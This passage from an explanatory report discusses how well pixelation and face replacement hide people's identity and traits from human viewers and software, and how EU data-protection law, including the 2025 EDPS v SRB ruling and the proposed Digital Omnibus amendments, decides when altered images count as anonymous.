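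A witness may worry less about a face search company than about a neighbor or a former partner. People who know the witness need no gallery or software, and they are much better than strangers at recognizing the witness in a poor picture. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Pixelation and Blurring on Masking the Identity*, Lander, Bruce and Hill showed volunteers pixelated television clips of famous people. The volunteers identified 55% of them with 10 pixels across the face and 78% with 20, and did better with moving pictures than with still ones. Merino and colleagues' volunteers, by contrast, did no better than guessing when they compared strangers' faces with about the same number of pixels, in pairs chosen to be difficult.

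In *Pixelating familiar people in the media* (2007), which also reports those percentages, Demanet, Dhont and colleagues tested how much of a person a newspaper has to cover. They showed 36 people head-and-shoulders photos of celebrities and strangers, with 8, 14 or 20 pixels across the face. The pixelation covered the face alone, the face and hair, or everything. They counted only celebrities whom the viewer could name from a clear photo.

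When only the face was pixelated, viewers identified at least 45% of the celebrities, even at the coarsest setting. At that setting, pixelating the hair as well made recognition harder, and including the shoulders and clothes made it harder still. At the finest setting, the size of the pixelated area made no difference, probably because viewers could still recognize the face.

Few people who need anonymity are famous, so *Masking the identities of celebrities and personally familiar individuals* (2017) compared celebrities, who are convenient for such tests, with fellow students of the 31 participants. Pixelation worked about equally well for both groups, and even the strongest level didn't fully prevent recognition. Close friends and relatives might be better than fellow students at recognizing a pixelated face.

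Tests on strangers can miss the risk that viewers will recognize people they know. In *Learning to Anonymize Faces for Privacy Preserving Action Detection* (2018), ten viewers judged whether two altered pictures showed the same person. They were right 53.3% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But when shown altered photos of 16 celebrities, the viewers correctly named about 20% of those they knew. Eight of the ten still thought the method would protect their own identity.

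*Privacy-preserving Optics for Enhancing Protection in Face De-identification* (2024) asked 106 people which of five faces was the source of a generated one, and 91.8% chose wrongly. Random guessing would be wrong 80% of the time, so the viewers did worse than chance. The generated face probably looked more like one of the other four than like its source. The test used only one generated face, and nothing suggests that the viewers knew the people shown, so it is weak evidence about whether acquaintances could identify the source.

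Software tests can't replace tests with human viewers either. *Evaluating Automated Face Identity-Masking Methods with Human Perception* applied eight masks to videos of drivers whose faces the participants had just learned from photos. Six of the masks reduced the participants' recognition to a very low level. A neural network's results on a similar task matched the human results in some ways but not others, so the researchers recommend testing masks with both people and software.

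### Learning someone's age, sex or health

Suppose a company anonymizes applicants' faces in interview videos to make hiring fairer. A reviewer who can still see that an applicant is about 60 or has a facial palsy can reject them for it without learning their name. A re-identification score doesn't measure this harm, because the reviewer hasn't identified the applicant.

Todt and colleagues used a program to estimate sex, race, age and emotion from clear photos and from their anonymized versions. The two sets of estimates were fairly similar for all the methods they tested. They counted this as an advantage because it suggested that the pictures were still useful, and Wei and colleagues likewise treat a surviving pulse signal as an advantage in their toolbox. Medical researchers may need this information, but an insurer could use it too. A publisher therefore has to decide which traits the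 recipients need and treat the others as leaks.

Measuring such a leak requires a different baseline from 1/*N*. If 70% of the applicants are under 40, a program that always answers "under 40" is right 70% of the time without looking at a face. An accuracy of 72% would then mean almost no leak, while 95% would mean a serious one. As with identity, the evaluator should retrain the program that predicts age on anonymized faces before trusting a low score.

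A generated face may differ from the original in apparent age or sex. That hides the true trait, but the reviewer may act on the false one. Replacing the face also leaves the rest of the picture unchanged. Aufschläger and colleagues cite a study in which AI models inferred private attributes with up to 76.4% accuracy from images that showed no people.

### When images are anonymous in law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to anonymous data, so a publisher may want to use a low re-identification score as legal evidence. Recital 26, part of the law's explanatory introduction, sets the test for anonymity. A parallel regulation for the EU's own institutions has a matching recital, which courts interpret in the same way. That recital, as reproduced by the legal research site Lexploria, requires considering "all the means reasonably likely to be used, such as singling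 out," whether by the controller (the organization that decides how to use the data) or by another person.

This test is broader than face recognition, because clothes, captions and a neighbor's memory can also identify someone. The mention of singling out also suggests that following an unnamed pedestrian from one camera to another could matter.

But the law doesn't count every conceivable attack. In *Breyer* (2016), as quoted by the law firm Keller and Heckman (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that the identifying information need not all be in one person's hands. But a means of identification is not reasonably likely to be used if the law prohibits it or if it takes so much time, cost and labor that the risk is insignificant in practice. Mondaq's *The art of staying anonymous* adds available technology and technological developments to these factors. Neither the recital nor these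 rulings set a rank-1 accuracy below which a face becomes anonymous.

In September 2025, the Court ruled on whose means of identification count. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which handles failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's former shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) objected that the SRB hadn't told the shareholders and creditors about sharing their comments.

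The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), a press release on *EDPS v SRB*, explains that such coded data are not always personal data for everyone. The same comments can be personal data for the organization that holds the key, but not for a recipient with no realistic way to identify the people who wrote them. However, the duty to inform people depends on whether the controller can identify them when it collects the data. The SRB therefore had to tell the writers about Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

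The case was about written comments, but the reasoning also applies to faces. Suppose a hospital anonymizes videos of patients, keeps the originals and sends the altered copies to a university. The hospital can match each copy to its original, as in the reverse test, so the copies probably remain personal data for the hospital. They may be anonymous for the university if it has no originals and no other realistic way to identify the patients. The hospital would still have to tell patients who receives the videos. If it posted the copies online instead, it would also have to consider whether acquaintances or face search companies could identify the patients.

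In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR's definition of personal data, as part of a package described in *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026). According to *When data relate to us*, by the digital rights network EDRi, the proposal would make the definition depend on a controller's own technical ability to identify people. EDRi warns that companies could then escape the law by claiming they can't identify anyone. For example, a mapping company without a face gallery could more easily argue that its blurred street photos are not personal data.

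The member states' governments agreed on their position on October 21, 2026. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, they want to keep the current definition and clarify the rules on replacing names with codes. Members of the European Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. In mid-November, the German news page *Digitaler Omnibus* still described the package as a proposal, so the existing definition remained in force.

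### Ordinary and worst-case attackers

The attacker in the legal test is usually stronger than the one in a naive test but weaker than the worst case. Todt and colleagues argue for testing the worst case, because people evaluating privacy technology mostly want to know how badly it can fail. If images withstand such an attack, including one that uses the body and the context, the publisher has good evidence that they are anonymous. If they don't, the publisher still has to ask who could realistically carry out the attack.

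Whether an attack counts as a means reasonably likely to be used depends largely on cost, time and labor. A naive attack requires almost no money, time or labor once the attacker has a gallery, so it will usually count. Retraining a recognizer takes more skill, but an employer with staff photos could pay someone to do it.

The legal test for identifiability also applies to each person individually, not to the average across a dataset. If an attack reliably identifies 1% of 10,000 people, the release contains personal data about 100 of them.
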